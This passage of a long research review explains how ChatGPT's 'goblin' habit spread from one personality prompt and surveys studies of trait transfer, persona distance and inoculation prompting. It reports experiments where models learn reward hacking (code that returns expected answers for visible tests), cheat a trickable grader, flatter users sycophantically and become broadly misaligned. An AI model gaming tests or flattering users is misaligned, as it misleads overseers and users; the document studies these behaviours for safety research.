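| Professional | −7% | 0.9 |

Mentions also fell under Efficient. They rose by 64% for users on the Default setting, so the default persona did change, but far less than Nerdy, where mentions increased fortyfold. OpenAI's help page describes Quirky as playful and fond of creative metaphors, Professional as formal and Efficient as plain, so the habit grew most in the styles closest to Nerdy. Similarity between contexts, which the toy model leaves out, may have affected how far the habit spread.

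Literal mentions of goblins could also reconcile the two sets of results. People ask about folklore and fantasy games, and there is no obvious reason the Nerdy reward would increase literal mentions in those answers. Suppose a fixed number of Default responses once contained 100 literal mentions and 2 metaphors. If the metaphors rose to 67 and the literal mentions stayed at 100, total mentions would rise by 64%, but metaphors would be more than thirty times as common. Counting the word alone would then greatly understate the change in Default responses.

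The two comparisons also measure different things. The training test compared the same model with and without one prompt, while the production figures compare two released models on whatever their users asked. Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, complains that OpenAI's account lacks absolute rates, confidence intervals and a breakdown by type of task. Those would help explain the mismatch. The training test is better evidence about transfer because it removes the prompt and keeps the rest of the comparison largely the same.

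### Two ways the habit could have spread

The first possible route is direct transfer through the model's weights, which are the same in every context. "Goblin" can become more common in ordinary responses this way even if no training example pairs it with an ordinary prompt.

The second route is through the training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, or as preference data, in which a person or a model has marked one response as better than another. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain the word "goblin", and the model then uses the word more often during training. Some of those outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to use it.

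This second route is accidental context distillation if the developer reuses responses written under the Nerdy prompt but drops the prompt. OpenAI does not say whether the reused outputs kept their original prompts. The first route could also contribute to the second, since direct transfer could put the habit in other personalities' outputs, which could then be reused as well.

There is separate evidence that each route can work. Zhao and colleagues, who also built a laboratory version of the goblin habit, used reinforcement learning to train a small model on coding problems under a single "programmer" prompt, with a grader that the model could trick. The model cheated on about 50% of problems under that prompt and on 42% to 55% under three others, one of which explicitly forbade cheating. They did not fine-tune the model on reused outputs, so the cheating must have spread through the shared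 weights.

For the data route, Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". These words are uncommon in published literature and pretraining data, but they occur in preference data that all current models have probably used, although stories of this kind are a small minority there. A modest amount of post-training data can apparently strongly affect a model's stock vocabulary, but Hamilton and Mimno only traced the words to their likely source and did not retrain a model without them.

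Comparing OpenAI's results with and without the Nerdy prompt supports direct transfer. Both rates rose together during training, and a loop that depends on a later round of fine-tuning would not produce that pattern within a single reinforcement learning run. However, OpenAI doesn't describe the run in enough detail to rule out a contribution from reused data.

GPT-5.5 appears to be a cleaner test because it never launched with the Nerdy personality. It still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside its Nerdy responses. The Nerdy prompt was not there to cause this, so the habit had become part of the model's default behaviour.

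It is less clear how GPT-5.5 picked up the creature words. A model released without the Nerdy personality can still have been trained with it. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, and OpenAI's account leaves open whether that training included the Nerdy reward. The words could also have come from GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, where OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The presence of these words in the data doesn't establish how much they contributed. To separate the two possible causes, OpenAI would have to train versions of the same model with and without the reward, and with and without the creature examples.

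Outside evidence confirms that the habit was real, but it was easy to miss. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written before OpenAI published its explanation, quotes the model-comparison site Arena. Arena had plotted creature words in responses from successive GPT models and said it gave GPT-5.5 no instruction to avoid them. The post also describes direct attempts to elicit goblins. With no system prompt, GPT-5.5 produced none in ten tries when asked to name a creature beginning with G, and none in ten answers about what it would like to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure.

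These results, which the author took as evidence against a training artefact, are weak evidence. If a habit shows up in 1% of responses, a sample of ten will contain no examples about 90% of the time. The questions also invited goblins as a subject, whereas the habit was to use them as metaphors. One commenter asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour, did get a goblin, said they liked it, and then saw goblins in every other turn. Context could evidently still bring out the habit strongly after the Nerdy personality was gone.

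### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's traffic dropped. Nerdy had produced two-thirds of goblin mentions, so we would expect a large drop even if the default persona had not changed.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When employees noticed its habit of mentioning goblins in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them, or various other animals and creatures, unless they were clearly relevant to the request. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people found this instruction after GPT-5.5's release, and that the attention prompted OpenAI to publish its explanation.

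PC Gamer calls the instruction a band-aid, which is fair for GPT-5.5. The instruction adds a context that suppresses the habit in Codex but doesn't change the model's default, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction. Changing the reward and the training data addresses the causes, and each change blocks a different route to the habit. But because OpenAI made both changes, we couldn't tell which route had mattered more if a later model stopped mentioning goblins.

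## 120 models each trained under one system prompt

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblins to one personality prompt, but one prompt isn't enough to explain why behaviour spreads from some contexts but not others. Zhao and colleagues taught two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, four behaviours under fifteen system prompts. They fine-tuned a separate model for each combination of base model, behaviour and prompt, which produced 120 models, each with only one system prompt in its fine-tuning data.

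The proposed explanation is the *Persona Hierarchy Model*, in which the default persona is common to all contexts and influences replies even when a prompt specifies a different one. Fine-tuning under a prompt that brings out a persona close to the default changes the default itself, so the new behaviour appears widely. Fine-tuning under a prompt that brings out a remote character mostly changes that character. The toy model's shared and local terms work similarly, but their split was the same in every context, whereas in the Persona Hierarchy Model it depends on how close the context is to the default.

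### A default that shows through contrary instructions

Zhao and colleagues motivate this idea with a small experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests. They then tested the original and retrained models under two system prompts, an instruction to refuse such requests and an instruction to accept everything. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model accepted.

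| System prompt | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Safety | 0% | 26.2% |
| Malicious | 76.1% | 100% |

The safety prompt stopped about three-quarters of the retrained model's acceptances, and the malicious prompt did not raise the original model's acceptance rate to 100%. In both cases, the model's default behavior still affected its replies when the prompt instructed the opposite. That fits a shared persona, but it would also happen if the training had made acceptance more likely in general, without involving a persona. Both system prompts asked for a one-word verdict, so the test with these prompts recorded only whether the model agreed to help, not what help it would have given.

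### One behaviour, one prompt

The first of the four behaviours was mentioning goblins. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer thousands of ordinary user messages under a prompt that combined the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt with an instruction to always include a goblin. They kept the answers that followed the instruction. For example, one answer to a user who asked for the time in Perth mentioned "the ancient wisdom of the goblins".

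The second behaviour was short reasoning on mathematics problems. The third was sycophancy. In its 1,000 training examples, a user proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant praises the user. In the test, the user's answer is wrong, and the researchers counted how often the model confirmed it. The fourth was *reward hacking*, or satisfying the measure of success without doing the task, for example by writing code that checks for the visible test cases and returns the expected answers.

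Most of the prompts described a role, from "You are a helpful assistant" through a secretary and a journalist to an angel, an amnesiac and an echo of extinct societies. One was gibberish. Another, the "playful mentor", was the opening line of the Nerdy prompt without the instruction about goblins. For each behaviour, the researchers used the same training examples under every prompt, then tested each trained model under all the prompts.

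### Narrowness

Write B(s; t) for how often a model trained under prompt t shows the behaviour when tested under prompt s. The *narrowness* of training under t is

Δ(t) = B(t; t) − the average of B(s; t) over the other test prompts s

The average across the other prompts leaves out any that ask for the behaviour outright. In one set of goblin models, the rate was 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under the others, so narrowness was 63.4 percentage points. When Qwen3-4B learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", the rates were 56.0% and 39.4%, so narrowness was 16.6 points. Reward hacking learned under the same prompt had rates of 69.0% and 69.5%, a narrowness of −0.5 points, so it was not tied to its training context. For reasoning length, which is not a rate, the paper uses the percentage by which answers are shorter under the training prompt than under the others.

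A narrowness score near zero can also mean that the model learned almost nothing. Rates of 5% and 4% give a score of 1 point, so the first term needs checking before anyone calls a behaviour broad. Because the score is in percentage points, a large relative rise in a rare behaviour, such as the one in the invented ChatGPT example, would barely change it.

### Distance from the default

Zhao and colleagues measured each prompt's distance from the default in the original model, before any of this fine-tuning:

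1. Under a given system prompt, the model reads 10,000 passages of web text, one at a time. The researchers record its activations at the last token of the input, just before a reply would begin.
2. They average these activations at each layer, which gives a persona vector for the prompt.
3. They do the same with no system message, which gives a vector for the default persona.
4. At each of nine middle layers they take the *cosine distance* between the two vectors, one minus the cosine of the angle between them, and average the nine results.

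The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. For example, the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4) have a cosine of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so their distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. The playful mentor was 0.0221 from the default, an angle of about 12 degrees.

This measure stops before the first word of the reply, whereas the role vectors of Lu and colleagues came from finished replies. It therefore includes anything the prompt changes, whether or not it relates to character. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) gave a small Gemma model padding text as long as a useful prompt, and the padding also shifted the model's activations substantially. A long prompt might therefore look distant partly because of its length.

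### Distant prompts kept the behaviour to themselves

The farther a training prompt was from the default, the more the behaviour stayed in its training context. Zhao and colleagues computed the correlation between distance and narrowness for each of four behaviours, and the average was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's abstract refers to similarity to the default, which would reverse the relationship, but the researchers measured distance. Rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few extreme prompts may account for some of the effect.

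An average correlation this high would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.0001 for both models). The individual correlations are much less certain because each rests on only fifteen points. The usual formula gives a correlation of 0.72 a 95% interval of about 0.33 to 0.90. Each combination also had only one model, so the effects of the random seed are mixed with those of the prompt.

Narrowness also depends heavily on the behaviour. Under the playful mentor prompt, it was 61.9 points for goblins, 26.0 for sycophancy and 18.5 for reward hacking, all at the same distance from the default. Zhao and colleagues therefore present distance as a way to rank training contexts for a given behaviour, not to predict how far any behaviour will spread.

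The goblin habit hardly appeared outside the playful mentor prompt, which makes the experiment hard to treat as a replica of the ChatGPT incident. The difference may be partly due to measurement, since OpenAI reported relative increases in a rare word. The training method also differed. OpenAI's habit came from reinforcement learning, and when Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning under a "programmer" prompt, cheating spread to every prompt they tried.

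Another of their experiments helps separate the effect of distance in character from that of unfamiliarity. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, using one of four unusual system messages in each run, and counted misaligned answers to general questions outside finance.

| System message in training | Under that message | Under other prompts | Narrowness |
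|---|---|---|---|
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 8.2 |
| A random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 11.4 |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 20.5 |
| "You are a homunculus" | 67.0% | 27.7% | 39.3 |

All four messages are rare, and a model could in principle use any of them as a trigger. The only one that assigns a character confined the behaviour best, though more than a quarter of answers given without it were still misaligned. This supports the persona account over simple conditionalization, in which any consistent marker should work. But the comparison includes only one persona and three strings, and Riché and Warncke found arbitrary prompts that suppressed traits in other contexts.

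### Is the default special?

The results might also have a simpler explanation: behaviour transfers between any two contexts the network represents similarly. A training prompt near the default might also be near many of the test prompts, and then the default would need no special role in the theory. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to check whether a training prompt's distance from the default predicts transfer better than its distance from each test prompt.

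Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, give evidence for the simpler explanation, using conversation topics as the contexts. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples in which sharing data is appropriate, such as publishing research data. The models then gave bad advice more often about private data, such as the records of an app's users, with the share of misaligned answers rising from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. Before training, the models represented questions about the two kinds of data very similarly, and training shifted both representations in similar directions.

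The reasoning does not depend on a persona. One step in the network might multiply its input *h* by a matrix *W*. If training changes *W* by Δ*W*, the output changes by *h*Δ*W*, so similar inputs lead to similar changes in output. To test this, Bakman and colleagues pushed the representations of the training questions away from those of the test questions during fine-tuning. In most settings this reduced the bad advice substantially. The models also learned the training answers somewhat less well (a final loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94), which could explain part of the reduction.

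### Where in the input the behaviour is carried

Chat software places the system prompt first, then the user's message, then a few fixed tokens that open the assistant's turn. The system prompt varies between contexts. Zhao and colleagues used *activation patching* to find which of these positions the learned behaviour depends on. As the fine-tuned model read a request, they replaced its activations at chosen positions in one layer with the original model's activations on the same text. If this made the behaviour less frequent, the replaced activations had been contributing to it.

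Patching the system prompt removed much of the goblin habit in the narrow models, while patching the tokens that open the assistant's turn removed little. The reverse was true of the model trained as a helpful assistant. Reward hacking depended more on the opening tokens in most models, but more on the system prompt in the narrower ones. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, patching the opening tokens at layer 16 cut reward hacking from 72% to 46%. Patching very early or late layers left the behaviour intact.

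Zhao and colleagues suggest that the default persona's influence passes through these opening tokens, which would explain how it reaches every context. But the tokens come after the system prompt, and a model's activations at each position draw on everything before it, so a behaviour transmitted through these tokens could still depend on context. Most of the reward hacking also remains after the drop to 46%, so no single layer accounts for all of it.

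### Earlier training changes later transfer

Correlations across prompts can't show that distance causes narrowness, so the researchers also trained models in two stages. They first taught one behaviour with no system prompt, then taught the same behaviour, or another, under a different prompt. The first stage made the behaviour taught in the second less narrow for every pair they tried. The effect was largest when both stages taught the same behaviour, as this table shows. The first two columns of figures give narrowness in points, and the last three give the average rate under prompts other than the second-stage one.

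| Behaviour | Narrowness, second stage only | Narrowness, both stages | Rate elsewhere, first stage only | Rate elsewhere, second stage only | Rate elsewhere, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | 63.4 | 4.8 | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| Sycophancy | 21.0 | 6.7 | 52.3% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
| Reward hacking | 51.0 | 5.8 | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

Much of this drop in narrowness was inevitable, because after the first stage the model already mentioned goblins almost half the time in every context. But the second stage also raised goblin mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%, whereas the same training on a fresh model left them at 0.4%.

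Even that comparison may make the theory look stronger than it is. Going from 46.4% to 68.0% multiplies the odds of a goblin by about 2.5. If the original model mentioned goblins in 0.16% of replies, the same increase in odds would bring that to 0.4%. The second stage could therefore have transferred equally well in both cases, but the effect would be visible only where goblins were already common.

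Pairs with two different behaviours avoid most of this problem. After goblin training under the default, sycophancy learned under other prompts had a narrowness of 7.4 points, down from 20.7. The goblin stage had also moved the other prompts' persona vectors closer to the default. If commercial models behave the same way, a developer who adds a new personality after long training of the default should expect the new personality's quirks to leak. This may be another reason the goblins spread in ChatGPT and not in the laboratory.

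In a more direct test, Zhao and colleagues deliberately moved the playful mentor prompt towards the default. They collected the model's responses to 8,000 web passages without a system prompt, then trained it to give the same responses under the playful mentor prompt. They then taught it each behaviour under that prompt as before. For comparison, they also trained the playful mentor to respond like other characters, and one unrelated character, the echo, to respond like the amnesiac. The last three columns give narrowness in points.

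| Extra training beforehand | Mentor's distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor responds like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor responds like the amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor responds like the angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor responds like the competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
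| Echo responds like the amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Training the mentor to respond like the default reduced narrowness the most for all three behaviours, and reward hacking became as common outside its training context as inside it. Two other starting prompts showed the same direction of change every time. This is the paper's best evidence that closeness to the default affects transfer.

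The unrelated training in the last row left the mentor's distance almost unchanged, yet sycophancy became 9 points less narrow and reward hacking 7.5 points narrower, so differences of that size between other rows may not mean much. Goblins stayed at 51.3 points even after the mentor had lost 94% of its distance from the default, so something besides distance was keeping them at that level.

A less theoretical description of the extra training is that it taught the model to ignore the playful mentor prompt. A model is less likely to tie a new behaviour to a prompt that makes no difference to its replies, so conditionalization would also predict wider transfer.

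### From one prompt to many

Each of the 120 models had a single training prompt, so the experiment does not directly test the effect of the number of contexts. It does suggest that the number of prompts alone would poorly describe varied training, since a hundred prompts close to the default could affect it very differently from a hundred far from it.

The toy model can be extended to include distance. Represent each context by a vector of length 1, with the cosine between two vectors as their similarity, and let the score for a behaviour be the dot product of the context's vector with a set of learned weights that start at zero. Suppose K training contexts all have the target 1, each has similarity ρ to the default, and any two of them have similarity σ. Equal training on all of them makes the weights a multiple α of the sum of their vectors. Each training context then scores α(1 + (K −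 1)σ), which training brings to 1, while the default scores αKρ. The default's final score is therefore

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)σ)

The earlier result, K/(K + 1), is the special case in which ρ and σ are both 0.5. The similarities below are invented.

| Training contexts | ρ | σ | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the default | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Remote and varied | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
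| Remote and alike | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Training under one system prompt is nearly enough to change the default persona if that prompt is close to the default. Prompts far from the default can also change it, but only if there are many and they differ from one another, because the default persona is then the main thing they have in common. Training on a hundred versions of the pirate prompt would leave the default persona almost unchanged.

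We can't put measured persona distances into this formula. A distance of 0.0221 means a cosine of about 0.98, which would predict almost complete transfer, but goblins learned under that prompt hardly transferred at all. If similarity controls transfer, it must be similarity in some smaller part of the activations.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, come closer to testing the effect of prompt variety. They fine-tuned models on examples that mixed a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as French with capital letters, under a prompt that requested the unwanted trait. A further 5% of the examples showed only the wanted trait. Giving those clean examples an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt instead of the request made the unwanted trait less frequent in other contexts, averaged over six setups. Using many different prompts for them reduced it further,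 with the same examples and amount of training.

That is evidence that variety helps a model learn to leave a trait out across contexts. But the varied prompts also differed in kind, and some explicitly told the model not to show the trait, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of prompts. The effects also differed between setups. With a poetic style, the single helpful-assistant prompt led to more leakage than requesting the style in every example.

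Training examples with varied wording may still share a cue that the model can learn. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code in response to requests that all explained, in many different ways, that the code was for teaching. Earlier tests of models trained on these examples had found no broad misalignment, but significant misalignment appeared when Dubiński and colleagues added a statement that the task was for educational purposes.

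It is unclear how far these results apply to commercial models, because the two base models are small and all 120 trained models used LoRA. The straight-line pattern in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* gives some reason to expect similar results elsewhere. In the largest model tested in that paper, which has 14 billion parameters, the slopes under LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13. But one of the five models, OLMo, had a slope of 0.16 for a pair of subjects where the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Real contexts also often build up over several turns or come from a document the user supplies, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether distance from the default predicts anything in those cases.

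## One training prompt compared with thousands of rephrasings

Zhao and colleagues varied the training prompt across their 120 models, but trained each model with only one. Other researchers have kept the training answers the same and varied the number of prompts. Most were studying inoculation prompting, so their experiments usually track two behaviours, one that the developer wants the model to keep when the prompt is removed and one that the developer doesn't.

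### Requesting the unwanted trait

Training examples that teach a model something useful often teach it something harmful too. In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the answers in those examples unchanged but adds a request for the harmful behavior to the prompt, during training only. Tan et al. and Wichers et al. each published the method in October 2025, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

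Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to short maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated chat questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered the chat questions in English, still often in capitals. When every example began with "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish with almost no capitalised text.

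Both groups attribute this to how much the model has left to learn. Suppose a model chooses between Spanish and English and gives Spanish a probability *p*. A training step on a Spanish answer raises the model's score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − *p*. *p* might be 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, in which case the instruction reduces 1 − *p* from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't cover capitals, so training still raises their score by the full amount.

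If this is right, the more strongly a prompt brings out a trait before training, the better training with it should suppress that trait. Wichers and colleagues found a noisy correlation of this kind in four settings. In one setting, the training examples were maths problems in which the user's guess was always correct, so they taught the model both to solve problems and to agree with the user.

A persona can also act as an inoculation prompt. Tan and colleagues first trained a Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers under one of those names. "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" was less effective at suppressing capitals.

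Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn capitalization less well, which the explanation above doesn't predict. Tan and colleagues could not explain this side effect, and they did not see it when they repeated the experiment on Qwen.

### Rephrasing the prompt

Conditionalization could produce that side effect because a model can tie every trait in the examples to a recurring prompt. Inoculation, by contrast, should affect only the trait the prompt describes.

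Rephrasing helps separate the two effects. When a request for playful answers is worded in thousands of different ways, its meaning stays the same, but no single wording recurs often enough for the model to rely on it. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports this test in seven setups. Most used several thousand rephrasings, and the two with small datasets used each wording at most twice.

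The clearest results came from training on about 10,000 ordinary requests whose answers combined two traits, such as French and playfulness. When the training prompts used one fixed request for the unwanted trait, the model showed little of either trait afterwards. When they used thousands of rephrasings of that request, the model regained most of the wanted trait and showed only slightly more of the unwanted one. Riché and Warncke also varied the number of rephrasings for two pairs of traits, and the wanted trait recovered while the unwanted one stayed low.

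The other setups were less encouraging for anyone hoping to use rephrasing as a fix. In the table, "misalignment" means emergent misalignment.

| Setup | Wanted and unwanted traits | Did irrelevant prompts suppress traits? | What rephrasing brought back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles | For example, French and playfulness | Strongly | Most of the wanted trait, little of the unwanted |
| Spanish and capitals | Each in turn | No, traits spread more | Both |
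| Bad medical advice | The advice and misalignment | Moderately | Most of both |
| Insecure code | The code and misalignment | Moderately | Misalignment, in full |
| Reward hacking | The hacking and misalignment | Moderately | Most of the misalignment |
| Online persuasion | Human-level persuasion and toxicity | Moderately | Inconclusive |
| Code that games its tests | The code and misalignment | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

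The irrelevant prompts included facts about honey and Venus, and personas such as a perfume designer. In the medical setup, the one that reduced misalignment was a chess player persona. Switching from one bland prompt to another could also reduce misalignment. A model trained on insecure code under Qwen's standard system prompt and tested as "a helpful assistant" showed significantly less misalignment than a model trained and tested with the helpful-assistant prompt.

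A few of these results have other explanations. Some inoculation prompts asked for exactly what the dataset taught, such as insecure code. The model could then match the training answers from the start, so it had almost nothing left to learn. That suppresses every trait, whether or not the model ties any of them to the prompt. The wanted and unwanted traits can also interfere with each other. When Riché and Warncke added a habit of citing sources to two of the datasets, inoculation increased that habit, possibly because misalignment or toxicity had been suppressing it. Rephrasing the prompt then brought back only some of the unwanted trait.

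Each result also comes from a single training run, so small differences between prompts mean little. The recovery of traits under rephrasing is more convincing because it appeared in several datasets. But some rephrasings may have been weaker requests than the original, and Riché and Warncke say they can't tell how much of the change came from weaker inoculation and how much from less conditionalization.

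### Banks of one to ten prompts

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) dealt with much of that problem by testing prompts both separately and together. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers that showed a bad trait, pairing each answer with an inoculation prompt picked at random from a small bank. After training, they removed the prompts and had another model score the trait from 0 to 100.

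A model trained without any defence scored 94.1 for sycophantic answers. Models trained with a single inoculation prompt averaged 5.6 across the nine prompts tested, with a range from 2.3 to 14.1. The score was 41.1 with a bank of three prompts, 79.5 with a bank of five, and 52.6 with a bank of four chosen for their strength. Weak wording is unlikely to explain the banks' higher scores, since every prompt tested alone worked far better than any of the banks.

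They also compared prompts with *preventative steering*, which adds a persona vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Both methods can be made stronger or weaker, so a fair comparison needed settings that impaired harmless learning by similar amounts. To measure this, the researchers capitalised every answer in a dataset of malicious answers. A selective defence should stop the model from learning malice while still letting it learn to write in capitals.

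They chose the smallest bank that preserved at least half of the capitalisation on a separate set of questions. This was a bank of three, which left 54.8% of letters in capitals, compared with 99.4% without a defence. They then chose the steering strength that came closest to this, at 50.8%. These calibration runs are also one of the most direct tests of the effect of the number of training contexts, because the answers stayed the same throughout. The table gives results on the main test questions.

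| Prompts in the bank | Malice score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| 4 | 49.1 | 62.7% |
| 5 | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| 10 | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| No inoculation prompts | 93.2 | 98.5% |

None of these prompts mentioned capitals, but after training with a single prompt that requested malice, the model almost never wrote in capitals once that prompt was removed. With ten training prompts, it wrote in capitals without them nearly as often as if it had been trained with no prompts at all. In the toy model, behaviour also spreads further as contexts are added, though the spread starts at one half.

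The remaining gap between the two traits roughly indicates how selective inoculation is. With three prompts, the model kept 51% of the undefended capitalisation and 35% of the undefended malice. With ten, it kept 99% and 87%. Across the banks of three or more prompts, the share kept was 11 to 18 percentage points lower for malice than for capitalisation. That part of the suppression depended on what the prompts said, while the much larger part that disappeared as the bank grew affected both traits.

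Much of the rise happened between two prompts and three, but this doesn't establish that three is a threshold. The larger banks were mostly the smaller ones with prompts added, so we can't separate the effect of having more prompts from the effect of the particular prompt added. Grant and colleagues based their error margins on differences between responses, which don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

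The results fit poorly with the persona selection model, which predicts that several requests for sycophancy, used in turn, will keep sycophancy out of the default persona as well as a single request does. With five requests, sycophancy came back almost in full. Conditionalization fits the results better, because a language model can more easily tie its behaviour to one recurring prompt than to five.

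Measurements from the start of training also support this. Grant and colleagues calculated how strongly the training signal pushed the model's activations along the persona vector for sycophancy. The push with a bank of prompts was within the range for single prompts, so a bank is no worse than its members at any one step. Grant and colleagues suggest the difference comes from consistency across steps. This is compatible with Riché and Warncke's view that inoculation works because the model quickly learns to show the trait only under the prompt, which removes the need to learn a general version. Rephrasing may slow that process.

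The length of training also affected the result. With the bank of three requests for malice, the model capitalised 9% as much as the undefended model after one pass through the data and 51% as much after three. A developer who stopped after one pass would have concluded that the prompts suppressed nearly all of the capitalisation.

These effects apply to traits that a model is still acquiring. Grant and colleagues took a model whose default persona already scored 91.7 for malice and trained it further on malicious answers. Using a bank of one to ten prompts in this training lowered the final score by at most 1.6 points compared with training without prompts.

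### The dispute over irrelevant prompts

Irrelevant prompts often suppressed traits in Riché and Warncke's experiments, but barely suppressed them in Grant and colleagues' experiments. Models trained on malicious answers with a single random sentence as the prompt were 97% as malicious as undefended models, and those trained with a neutral instruction were 95% as malicious. When the prompt requested sycophancy, a different bad trait, malice scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the wording.

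Both original inoculation papers at least partly support Grant and colleagues. Wichers and colleagues report that irrelevant changes to the prompt had a much smaller effect than real inoculation prompts. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled an effective prompt about faulty code but did not mention the faults, and it did not prevent misalignment.

Grant and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the system prompt used in testing. They had put the inoculation prompts in the user's message and kept the same system prompt, "You are an LLM chatbot", in training and testing, so part of the training context was still present when they measured the trait. When they tested with Qwen's standard system prompt instead, the malice score of the model trained with three prompts fell from 31.6 to 1.2, while the undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. Most of the malice that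 remained despite the defence therefore depended on the unchanged system prompt.

This explains why two laboratories could measure different amounts of conditionalization after similar training, but it probably doesn't settle the question. Grant and colleagues also tested the training recipe of Tan and colleagues, using the irrelevant text as the entire system prompt in training and Qwen's standard prompt in testing. Even with this complete change of system prompt, the irrelevant text suppressed neither malice nor capitals.

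The kind of trait may matter as well. In a reply to a comment on their post, Riché and Warncke suggest that conditionalization may first weaken traits that are only a by-product of what the data teaches. Misalignment that emerges from insecure code is a by-product, whereas every answer in Grant and colleagues' data was malicious. This can't be the whole explanation either, because irrelevant prompts strongly suppressed French and playfulness, which the data taught directly. It seems that training with an irrelevant prompt can make a trait depend on that prompt, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

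### Putting the good examples under varied prompts

Rephrasing an inoculation prompt tends to make both the wanted and unwanted traits appear without the prompt, because each rephrased example shows both. Dymkiewicz and colleagues varied the prompts only on the 5% of examples that showed just the wanted trait, and kept the inoculation prompt on the rest. In the full version of their method, *stratified inoculation prompting*, they also repeated the examples with only the wanted trait until they made up a quarter of the training data.

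The clean examples were split roughly equally among four kinds of prompt: up to 50 versions of "You are a helpful assistant", up to 1,000 unrelated facts, up to 1,000 instructions to do the opposite of the unwanted trait (such as giving careful financial guidance), and one direct instruction to ignore the inoculation prompt.

The table shows how strongly the unwanted trait appeared, from 0 to 100, under prompts that didn't ask for it. The first three columns of scores come from models trained on the same examples, without repetition, but with different prompts on the clean examples. The last column shows the full method. Each score is the average of three training runs.

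| Unwanted trait | Inoculation prompt on clean examples | One ordinary prompt | Many prompts | Many prompts, clean examples repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50.8 | 31.3 | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| Capitals | 31.4 | 28.9 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| Poetic style | 19.8 | 29.8 | 24.4 | 14.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 61.7 | 50.8 | 41.8 | 31.6 |
| Harmful financial advice | 80.5 | 61.8 | 44.7 | 28.6 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 75.2 | 56.1 | 58.5 | 29.7 |

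Using many prompts instead of one ordinary prompt made a large difference for capitals and financial advice but almost none for sycophancy. Results for medical advice were slightly worse, by less than the margin of error. Repeating the clean examples helped in all six cases. It also helped ordinary inoculation, but on average less than it helped training with varied prompts.

The full method generally kept more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation. For example, the score for French rose from 52.9 to 71.2 in the models that were supposed to learn French without capitals. The exception was technical vocabulary in financial advice, where the score fell from 87.9 to 80.1. The method also reduced misaligned answers to general questions in all three experiments with harmful advice. In the financial experiment, they fell from 28.5% to 12.6%.

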